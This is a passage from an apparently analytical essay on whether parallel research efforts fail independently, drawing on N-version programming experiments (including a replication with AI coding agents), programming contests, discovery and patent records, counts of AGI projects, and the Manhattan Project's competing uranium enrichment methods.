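Combining several motives in one program can also reduce the number of firms able to make another attempt. The number of main American fighter manufacturers fell from eight in 1985 to three by the time of RAND's study, while the armed services were pursuing joint aircraft. RAND notes only that the two trends coincided, and mergers could have happened anyway.

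Funders can also share a component and build different machines around it, as the industries Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe do with motors and chips. The Air Force and Navy fighters planned before the F-35 would have used the same engine. Families and factories that want different robots could still benefit from the same improvements in motors. Funders can instead develop a machine for one user and adapt it for others later. The Navy developed the F-4 and the A-7 for itself, and the Air Force then bought modified versions. RAND recommends a joint programme for new fighters and other complex aircraft only if the services' requirements are identical and stable.

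## Contests and experiments with parallel teams

Researchers have given the same small problem to many people or computer programs at once and recorded how often the attempts failed together and how good the best result was. This comes close to an experiment that is impossible for large projects, such as developing the Space Shuttle a second time with four teams instead of one and comparing the results.

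### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by people working separately fail independently of one another. They had 27 students each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students could use any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program took about 48 hours of work on average and had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

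Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes involved students from both universities, even though the two groups worked 3,000 miles apart. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the tests. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the instructions after an earlier experiment and did not blame them for the mistakes. They suggested that some parts of the problem may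 be hard for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes, or that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

The table shows how often all versions fail together, calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts and averaged over all possible pairs and trios. Engineers usually take a majority vote among several versions, which requires most of them to be right, but this figure is more relevant here because a technology needs only one group to succeed.

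| Versions | Tests per million on which all fail | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

A second version therefore removed about 98% of the failures. But someone who assumed the versions failed independently would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of 36 for two versions and about 7,000 for three.

### The dispute over the result

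Algirdas Avizienis, who led the development of this method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), rejected the study. He wrote in *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990) that its numbers measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He thought a proper process needs written rules for isolating the teams and a coordinating team that controls all communication with them. He also objected to the word "experiment", because an experiment should be repeatable.

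His group's own evidence came from a UCLA study in which six teams wrote an aircraft landing program, each in a different programming language. The teams removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had not published how often its programs failed together. Knight and Leveson's programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA studies that reported failure rates. In one of those studies, the average program failed on 27% of the tests, although the tests may have been unusually hard. They added that the UCLA instructions were 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the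 teams little room to differ.

Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger case, partly because they concluded only that independence did not hold for their particular problem. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to UCLA's, also rejected independence. Neither side had a controlled comparison to settle the separate question of whether a stricter process would reduce joint failures.

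Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original instructions to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those also passed all of the million tests that followed. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

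Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle passing through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using a different company's agent often didn't prevent the same failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents where both sometimes failed, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests.

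Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Voting worked well against one program that failed 10,469 times, but much less well against the shared mistake. Nearly a third of the possible trios still failed, almost all of them on about 419 tests each.

### More contestants on one problem

Knight and Leveson's students were not competing, so the number of participants gave them no reason to change how hard they worked. In Loury's model of a patent race, by contrast, each firm spends less as more rivals join. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani looked for a similar effect in the records of TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests.

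At each event, TopCoder divided the entrants, typically several hundred, into online rooms of up to 20 people. Every room got the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and people competed mainly against others in their room. The study counts one room working on one problem as one contest, so its 9,661 contests involve only 645 different problems.

These are field data from 2001 to 2007, and the researchers did not set the room sizes. Sizes varied because the number of entrants rarely divided evenly and some people signed up but did not appear. The absentees had not seen the problems or their rivals' names, so they could not have been avoiding a hard contest. Boudreau and colleagues compared only rooms that worked on the same problem, which removes differences between problems and dates, and adjusted for the contestants' skill ratings. The skill adjustment matters most for the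 early years, because TopCoder began assigning people to rooms at random only in 2004.

Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by about five points, compared with a typical average of 283. The best score fell less than the others, and on the most uncertain problems it rose as competitors joined. Effort also fell less on those problems.

A simplified calculation shows why uncertainty matters. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 15 people scores 1.74 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 scores 1.87. If five more competitors lower everyone's score by 25 points, the best score rises only if the standard deviation is more than about 190 points. The extra contestants therefore lower the best score when everybody uses the standard method and gets similar results.

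Boudreau and colleagues measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields, such as geometry or graph theory, that it draws on. Problems in a single field usually have a standard method. When TopCoder asked how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, 82% of the 264 answers were correct. When it set a problem about basketball tactics that combined three fields, 338 people opened it and 47 solved it. These examples suggest that problems that combine fields may be harder as well as more uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores varied more on such problems. The top-rated contestant also won less often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

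Almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the results do not show what a second or third competitor adds. The study also uses scores as a proxy for effort. Since everyone had the same 75 minutes, people could try less hard only by concentrating less.

### How much groups should see of each other's work

TopCoder's contestants could see who had submitted an answer but could not see the answers until the programming time ended. Research groups learn much more about one another while they work. In Zollman's simulations, sharing every result sometimes led everyone to abandon the better method, and experiments have tested whether people make similar mistakes.

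In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. The players searched a map for oil, and each could see where three others had drilled and what they had found. News of a good spot could reach everyone in fewer steps in some groups than in others. The groups in which news travelled quickly did better, although earlier research had suggested that the slower groups would do better on a difficult map because they would not all copy a mediocre spot too early.

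Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found the opposite in 2016. Their players combined virtual ingredients to make medicines. In some groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while other groups of the same size were only partly connected. Players tended to copy whoever was most successful, so the fully connected groups soon lost most of their variety. The partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex medicines that no fully connected group found.

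In Mason and Watts's task, a good spot on the map was useful by itself, and anyone who heard about it could drill there at once. In Derex and Boyd's task, however, the best medicines combined the products of two separate lines of development, so a group that copied its early leader lost one of the two lines it needed.

Suppose a technology needs two lines of research, and six people can work on either. If everyone copies the first success, they develop only one line. If three separate pairs each choose a line at random, both lines get developed with probability 1 − 2 × 0.5³ = 75%. The pairs would still fail if they never shared their results, because each pair develops only one line.

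The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mason and Watts gave every player only three contacts, so even the best-connected groups were far from fully connected. They also measured each group's average success, which rises whenever people copy a good result. Someone who wants a new technology to exist cares more about the best result. Derex and Boyd's task is probably the closer comparison for the many technologies that combine parts developed by different groups.

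### Searches that a computer can repeat

Researchers can use computer programs to repeat the same search many times and change one condition. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this with language models that had to find a good solution with a limited number of queries. In one task, the model looked for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven lower ones. The researchers gave it either one run of 48 queries or several shorter runs totaling 48 queries, and kept the best answer.

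Splitting the queries among separate runs usually helped, although it cannot beat the best possible single run, which could ask all the same questions and find the same best answer. On the hidden curve, the small model GPT-5 nano averaged 31% of the maximum score in one run and 74% with four runs of 12 queries. The models tended to find one of the lower peaks early and spend the rest of their queries near it, while a new run started somewhere else. Among the exceptions, one model's score fell from 91% to 85% on a different task when its queries were split in two.

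JafariRaviz and colleagues also worked out when splitting should help. Let q(x) be the chance that one run succeeds with budget x. Splitting the budget into p independent runs is better if

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x).

They proved that if q(x) = cx^α, with α between 0 and 1, splitting the budget helps whenever it is below some threshold and never above it. With this q, doubling one run's budget less than doubles its chance of success.

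For example, suppose a run's chance of success is proportional to the square root of its budget. If one full run succeeds 20% of the time, each half-size run succeeds 14% of the time, and at least one of two succeeds 26% of the time. If one full run succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of two half-size runs succeeds 87% of the time. Two half-size runs are more likely to produce a success when the full run's chance is below about 83%.

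The result depends on the shape of the curve. If every query had the same chance of success whatever came before, splitting would make no difference. If each run first required paying for a laboratory, as in the earlier example of a $120 million budget, splitting could easily reduce the chance of success.

Some of the benefit came from starting fresh, which does not require several runs. When the researchers periodically replaced a model's record of its work with a short summary, its score on the hidden curve rose from 33% to as much as 62%. A simple hand-written search rule scored 97%. The models were small or had little or no time to reason, so the gains may be smaller for stronger models.

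Separate runs help less if they all get stuck in the same place. Cazenave (2026), in *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design*, ran 100 searches at once for RNA molecules that fold into a required shape. The rule 1 − (1 − p)^n fit the results well on easy puzzles but badly on hard ones, where separate searches kept arriving at the same partial designs with the same faults.

Cazenave first let the searches share their best designs, which made them much faster. On one hard puzzle, searches that shared designs got down to three wrong pairs of chemical letters in 28 minutes, while separate searches took five hours. But sharing also made the designs more alike. Requiring designs to differ by a minimum number of letters did not prevent this. On another puzzle, the seven leading designs differed in 3% to 10% of their letters but still had the same five faults.

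The solution was to let the shared list hold only one design for each set of faults, so the searches had to work on designs that failed in different ways. Without this rule, the searches reached five wrong pairs after 22 minutes and had not improved on that more than five hours later. With the rule, they took 70 minutes to reach five but got down to two after about two and a half hours.

This suggests that the variety of research efforts can be judged in practice by whether they fail in the same cases. Two robot hands with different motors and software may still drop the same objects, in which case the second adds less than one would expect from its different parts.

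Most of Cazenave's comparisons come from single runs on one or two puzzles. The complete system solved a median of 96 out of 100 puzzles within half an hour each, compared with 90 for the best earlier program. But the system also had other improvements, so the difference does not measure the value of keeping faults varied.

### From hours to decades

All these tasks had a solution, and the organisers could reliably recognise it. Such experiments therefore cannot show how often a whole approach to a new technology is unworkable, which can matter more than how many groups are trying.

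The experiments give good evidence that keeping groups apart is not enough to make them independent. Students, coding agents and search programs all failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The size of the effect is harder to generalize. On the same radar problem, students had ten times the expected number of joint failures and AI agents had about four times, so there is no standard correction to apply to a field such as robotics.

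The fall in effort on TopCoder is weak evidence about long research programmes. A TopCoder contestant gives up the same 75 minutes whoever wins, whereas firms often have costs that continue only until someone wins. In Lee and Wilde's model, such costs lead each firm to spend more as rivals join. Over decades, research groups can also leave the field, switch approaches or hire one another's staff, which Knight and Leveson's students could not do.

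Starting again is also far easier for a computer program than for a laboratory. When Cazenave's 100 searches all got stuck together, the program could discard them and restart within seconds. A laboratory that starts again loses years of work and has to persuade its funders to pay a second time.

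## What publication, patent and project records show

Research records show how often two groups reached the same result independently. If this is common, a technology rarely depends on any one group. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun the history of physics without Einstein to see whether someone else would have found relativity. For some fields, other records show how many groups are pursuing a goal and how much their work differs.

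### Famous cases and measured rates

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at almost the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases in 1922, and Robert Merton collected 264 in 1961. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists show only that simultaneous discovery is possible. They can't show how common it is, because nobody listed the discoveries that only one person made.

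To measure how often a project has a successful rival, one has to start from projects in general. Clancy reviews several attempts to do this. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He found that 63% had lost at least one result during their careers to someone who published first, and 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished, and so doubles the 1.2% to about 2.5% per project. That rate is compatible with the 63%, since someone who completed 39 projects at that rate would have a 63% chance of losing at least one result. The 1.2% may be too low, because scientists who had lost a result and moved on would no longer call that project current.

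Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Later papers used 3,488 of them, and for 197 of those (5.6%), more than one paper had introduced the word in the same year. Some of these papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is more plausible.

To find simultaneous discoveries, Michaël Bikard searched for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about 0.04%. A pair counted only if both papers had at least five citations and at least three papers with accessible full text cited them together. If only one paper in a hundred could meet those conditions, the rate among eligible papers would be nearly 4%. The pairs are therefore useful for studying simultaneous discoveries but give little indication of how common such discoveries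 are.

Patent records give the lowest estimate of how often two groups make the same invention. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else applied first. When two groups applied to patent the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%, even assuming that every decision concerned a true double invention. But a firm that learns a rival was first may never apply, in which case its work doesn't appear in these records.

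### Races to solve the same protein

The most careful measurement comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nearly all journals require them to deposit a structure in a database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database keeps the deposit secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit and publication dates to find cases where two teams had finished structures of the same or a very similar protein before either result was public.

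In one such race, a team in Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team. The Irvine result became public in June and the Leiden result in August, and the two structures were almost identical.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017. About 5% of projects were in a race, and 2.9% lost one. Unlike Bikard's method, theirs can detect a losing project that nobody published or cited. But it applies to a field where each question has one right answer and almost everyone uses the same technique, so duplicates are probably more common there than in most research.

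But 2.9% is an undercount for that field. Hill and Stein left out races in which the teams finished less than two weeks apart, which include some of the clearest simultaneous discoveries. They also counted only teams that had already deposited a finished structure when they lost. In a smaller sample with the necessary dates, 979 projects lost at that stage, while 1,778 lost earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. If the same ratio held throughout the database, about 8% of projects lost a race during the roughly two years between data collection and publication. Counting teams that gave up before depositing anything would raise that share.

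The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27% on average, which is higher than the rate in the database comparison. They may have been thinking of papers that overlap more loosely with their own, which the comparison would not detect.

They also expected a losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, but the actual difference was 21%. Models of scientific competition that assume the first discoverer gets all the credit are therefore too extreme, at least for this field.

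A smaller penalty for finishing second may lead more teams to work on the same project. Suppose two equally capable teams work on a structure that will earn its first discoverer 100 citations. If the loser gets nothing, each team can expect 50, and one of them could gain by switching to an uncontested project worth more than that. If the loser gets 21% fewer citations than the winner, each can expect about 90, so a team would gain only by switching to a project worth more than 90. If they believe the penalty is 59%, that threshold falls to about 70. Because scientists overestimate the penalty, they may spread over more projects than they would if they knew its true size.

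Losing teams sometimes do more than duplicate the winner's work. Teams that lost before depositing a structure but carried on took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams that lost after depositing one. They also more often included extra structures in their papers, studied what the protein does, and used the winner's published structure to help complete their own.

### If the first discoverer had given up

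The rate of simultaneous discovery gives a way to estimate how long the world would wait for a result if the first discoverer abandoned it. Clancy supposes that a project takes a year, with a 2% to 3% chance that a rival publishes first. If the scientist drops the project and the chance that someone else publishes the result stays the same every year, the probability that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

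| Yearly chance that someone else gets the result | Chance that nobody does in 20 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
| 0.8% | 85% | 86 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

The conclusion depends on how long a project takes. If the 2% to 3% chance is spread over two years, the yearly chance halves, and the probability that nobody repeats the result in 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%. But in structural biology, a chance of about 8% over two years implies about 4% a year, which puts that probability at 44%. Clancy's better-than-even odds that nobody would repeat the result are therefore doubtful for that field, though they are plausible for research whose questions are less standardised.

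Clancy acknowledges that two assumptions are weak, namely that the yearly chance of someone repeating an idea stays constant and that it is the same for every idea. The chance could rise as knowledge in neighbouring areas makes the result easier to find, or fall as researchers lose interest in the subject. If the chance is 1% for 90% of ideas and 15% for the rest, the average is 2.4%. Applying that average to every idea implies that 62% of ideas would go unrepeated for 20 years, but the true share is 74%, because the few popular ideas account for most of the average.

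Rediscovery is hard to observe directly because once a result is public, the people most able to find it again have little reason to try. Patent offices record some cases in which inventors try anyway. In a sample of US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, about 14% later led an examiner to reject someone else's application as not new. Many of those applicants could fix the problem by narrowing their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patented inventions had a true repeat over a decade, or about 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this figure, which leaves out inventors who searched the patent records and stopped, and includes people who copied an invention and hoped to get away with it.

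All these rates concern a particular result, which is narrower than a technology. If another group reaches the same capability by a different approach, the two do not count as the same discovery in either the patent records or the lists of famous cases. The records therefore understate how replaceable a single group is when several approaches lead to the goal.

### Results that many people expect to matter

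Important results probably have more people looking for them. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins in a race averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other papers. But scientists might cite papers on a protein more because two teams published on it at once, so this comparison alone does not show that importance attracts rivals.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) got around this by predicting how many citations each structure would receive from what scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, a relative increase of 60%. Scientists also finished the promising structures faster and less accurately. Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins in the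 data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

If an important result has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the probability that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy's 10% is an illustration, not a measurement, and a 60% increase on 2% or 3% would give only 3% to 5%. The best support for a higher number comes from projects in Hill and Stein's data where one of the racing teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Of these projects, 8.1% lost the race in the few months between deposit and publication. However, Hill and Stein selected them partly by where the papers were published, which nobody could have known in advance.

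Clancy concludes that the main body of scientific and technical knowledge would be reached whoever worked on it, but that the details depend a lot on who did. The results most likely to be missed or delayed are those whose importance nobody expected. Few people look for such a result, so if one group gives up, the next attempt may be decades away.

This suggests that a technology with many motives behind it, such as a household robot, would not depend much on any single firm. It might still depend on an obscure result from a field with only one or two research groups, which a count of robot makers would not show.

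### Science divided by war and politics

Wars have sometimes cut scientific communities off from each other, which lets us check whether both sides still make the same discoveries. The First World War delayed journals from enemy countries by more than a year and largely ended international conferences. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, who found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They also compared paper titles and found that, before 1914, American papers were about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. During the war, the similarity to enemy papers fell every year. Scientists on the two sides were moving to different topics instead of making the same discoveries in parallel.

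The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that produced major results in probability and other fields over four decades. American mathematicians did far less in those fields than one would expect from their numbers. When contact resumed around 1990, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet mathematician about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Diaconis had already asked everyone in America who seemed likely to know, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

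American mathematicians began to cite Soviet papers much more often after the Soviet Union collapsed, which suggests that they had been missing useful results. But the number of papers mathematicians published and how often those papers were cited did not change much. Clancy suggests that either the most important ideas had already crossed the border or both sides had found them independently. One could test the second explanation by looking for American equivalents of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had stayed inside the country. Clancy does not know of anyone who has done this.

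In both cases, separation made the two communities' work more varied, as in the simulations and experiments where groups that communicated less kept more methods in use. It also kept researchers from useful answers for decades. Neither case isolates the effect of separation, because some papers still passed between the communities and the two mathematical communities also differed in their teachers and traditions.

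### Counting the groups that work on AI

Even before a technology exists, researchers can count the groups trying to build it. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to list every active project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. They found 72 projects in 37 countries.

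An earlier survey by the same institute had found 45 projects in 2017, so the number seemed to have grown by 60% in three years. Almost all of that apparent growth came from better searching. With the new methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 70 projects that had been active in 2017, so the actual increase was about two. Of those 70 projects, 13 had become inactive by 2020, or about 7% a year, and 15 others had appeared.

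Many of the 72 projects shared staff or a parent organisation, or worked together directly, so they were not 72 independent attempts. The largest had more than 100 times as many people as the smallest, so counting each as one exaggerates the contribution of the small ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues also excluded many projects that were described by their own members as working on general intelligence but showed no other sign of it. Including them would have raised the count.

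The survey also missed some real projects. It relied on public information, mostly in English, and its makers call the total a lower bound. They found no large government project and only nine projects with military connections, most of which involved basic research. These findings are weak evidence about secret programmes, which would try not to leave public traces.

The count is now six years old, but no later survey of the same kind seems to have replaced it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still cited it in October 2026. The nearest recent measure is a count of AI models instead of projects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models released in 2025, including 50 from the United States and 30 from China. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

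These 95 models represent far fewer than 95 efforts, since a company that releases 19 models is still one group. The list is also selective. The research organisation Epoch AI chooses the models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations. To find large models from lesser-known developers, it searches public leaderboards for scores as high as those of models known to have used enormous amounts of computing. A developer that keeps its model private would not appear on those leaderboards.

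### Shared chips and hidden methods

AI developers with different owners still depend on the same suppliers. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. A long interruption at TSMC would delay nearly every developer at the same time, although they could keep using the chips they already had.

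Training data could be another shared obstacle. Most large models learn from text written by people, and according to one set of projections, developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Researchers have not yet shown that AI-generated text can fully replace it in the first stage of training. A method that needed less text would relieve the shortage.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the developers' methods differ, or whether two companies are making the same mistake. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and only four models had fully open code. In 2020, models with open code and models with withheld code were about equally common. Several leading companies have also stopped disclosing the size of their models and training data.

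### Whether AI research has narrowed

Published papers partly show how varied research is. In 2020, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed AI papers posted online and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years, even though the field was expanding quickly. Research involving companies was less varied than university research and was cited more. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which trains large networks on large amounts of data.

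Companies have become more dominant in building leading models since then. They produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, while universities on their own produced one. If company research is still less varied than university research, the most capable systems probably come from a narrower range of methods than the field as a whole. But the 2025 figures don't measure how the models' methods differ, so they can't confirm that the narrowing continued.

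The spread of research across countries is a poor measure of how many different approaches are being tried, because laboratories in different countries may all be using the same one. Stanford HAI finds that AI publications are becoming more evenly distributed around the world, even as a small number of organisations build the leading systems.

AI may also be changing the variety of research in other sciences. In a 2026 study, Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers and used a language model to identify those that relied on AI tools. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. However, AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

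Part of this difference may reflect who uses AI and where, since productive scientists may have adopted it earlier and it is easiest to apply to subjects that already have plenty of data. The narrowing is small compared with the increase in output, so AI could help scientists finish existing lines of research much faster while slightly reducing the number of new ones. That would speed up technologies that are already close to being reached and do less for those that need an unfashionable idea.

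### Whether one approach is enough

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. If they were right, and if most AI developers were relying on scaling, then most of the field faced the same obstacle.

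AI has since advanced quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time until general intelligence arrives have fallen fast, that many people now expect it within a decade, and that a few think it already exists. They also say that AI agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. The pessimism of 2025 therefore looks less justified than it did, at least as a forecast of how far the field could get.

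This evidence doesn't directly answer the survey's question, because developers have changed their methods as well as scaling them up. Stanford HAI reports that the computing used for training kept rising while the reported size of models stayed near a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for three years. Better data can partly make up for smaller size. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, on several tests because OLMo's developers had selected and cleaned its training data more carefully.

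Developers who can change their methods may get past an obstacle that would stop everyone who kept to the methods of 2025. The survey question was about a fixed approach, but the groups counted in these records revise theirs every few months, often in the same direction.

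## Programmes that backed several approaches at once

Economists who recommend parallel research often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its leaders paid for several ways of making the explosive material and two ways of setting it off, and they had a working bomb less than three years after General Leslie Groves took charge. Covid-19 vaccines, which also came from several technologies at once, arrived even faster. But companies tested hundreds of drugs for Alzheimer's disease before one clearly slowed it, and HIV researchers have tried very different vaccines without finding one that works. This contrast has more to do with what the approaches had in common than with how many there were.

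### Five routes to a nuclear explosive

A nuclear explosive is a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release enough new neutrons to split others. Physicists knew of two that might work, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 is hard to separate because it makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and its atoms weigh almost the same as the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate because it is a different chemical element from uranium, but it must first be made in a nuclear reactor, and in early 1942 nobody had a working one.

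In May 1942, according to Scherer, the government was backing five routes and expected each to cost about $100 million. Three of them separated uranium-235:

- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often.
- A centrifuge spins the gas, so that the heavier molecules collect at the edge.
- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms past a magnet, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply.

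The other two made plutonium in reactors, one using graphite to slow neutrons and the other using heavy water. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010) treats the reactors as one route, so it counts four routes in total.

The choice fell largely to the chemist James Conant. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Conant's warning that anyone who dropped a method might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could separate them by six months or a year. Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, adds that Conant thought Germany might be a year ahead and that a delay of three months could be fatal. Conant also worried that scientists whose method lost would complain in public, and backing every method was partly a way to avoid this.

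The favourite kept changing.

| Date | Most promising way to get uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| December 1941 | Centrifuge and gaseous diffusion |
| May 1942 | No clear favourite |
| Autumn 1942 | Electromagnetic separation |
| Early December 1942 | Gaseous diffusion |

In autumn 1942 the scientific committee considered spending everything on electromagnetic separation, but Conant dissuaded it. Weeks later a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce a significant amount of uranium, though both methods were eventually needed to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

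Many American scientists at first considered the centrifuge the best hope. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* describes how it fell behind. By autumn 1942 the experimental machine was achieving only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, so a plant planned for 6,000 centrifuges might need 25,000. The full-size model shook violently at certain speeds, and its motors and bearings kept failing. In November the project's leaders decided against a centrifuge plant, although they paid for some research until January 1944.

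Reed found in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that by the time the project's centrifuge research ended, pilot machines had come close to the theoretical yield and a full-size prototype had run at nearly production speed. Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. The approach was workable but too slow for the project's deadline, and a programme with ten more years might have been wrong to drop it.

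President Roosevelt approved $500 million in December 1942, and the project eventually spent about $2.2 billion. To save time, its leaders skipped the pilot plants in which engineers normally find mistakes cheaply. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works on 1 December 1942, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

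### From competing methods to a production line

For two years the Manhattan Project's leaders treated the methods as competitors. By spring 1944, none of the methods for enriching uranium was working well enough for a bomb.

The bomb project's scientists got help from thermal diffusion, a method they had already rejected. It holds a fluid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules drift towards the hot pipe. In early 1943 the scientists had considered using it for the whole enrichment process. They calculated that a plant making bomb-grade uranium this way would take 600 days to reach steady operation and could deliver nothing before 1946. Philip Abelson was developing the method for the US Navy, which had a different motive and kept working on it because it wanted nuclear power for submarines.

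According to the Department of Energy, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to Groves in April 1944 and suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the electromagnetic plant. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental thermal diffusion plant.

By spring 1945 the three methods were used in series, with each plant feeding the next. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9%, gaseous diffusion to as much as 23%, and electromagnetic separation to as much as 90%. Even the first step, from 0.72% to 0.9%, put a quarter more uranium-235 into every load that the next plant received.

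Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects can combine approaches, add new ones and move people between them, as well as wait and pick a winner. The rule 1 − (1 − p)^n leaves out these options because it treats each approach as a complete success or a complete failure. Suppose three plants working separately would each have made a third of the uranium for one bomb by August 1945. The rule would count all three as failures, even though their combined output would be enough for a bomb.

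Approaches can be combined only if one produces something another can use. Two half-finished aircraft, for example, can't be combined this way. But each uranium enrichment plant took in uranium and put out richer uranium, so engineers could connect the plants without redesigning them.

Replacing parts during development is more common. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, examined 24 postwar American weapon projects and found that only three ended up with the engine their designers had first chosen. Nine went through three or more engines. A plan that lists all the approaches at the start and then only eliminates them is therefore a poor description of ambitious engineering.

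### Two bomb designs

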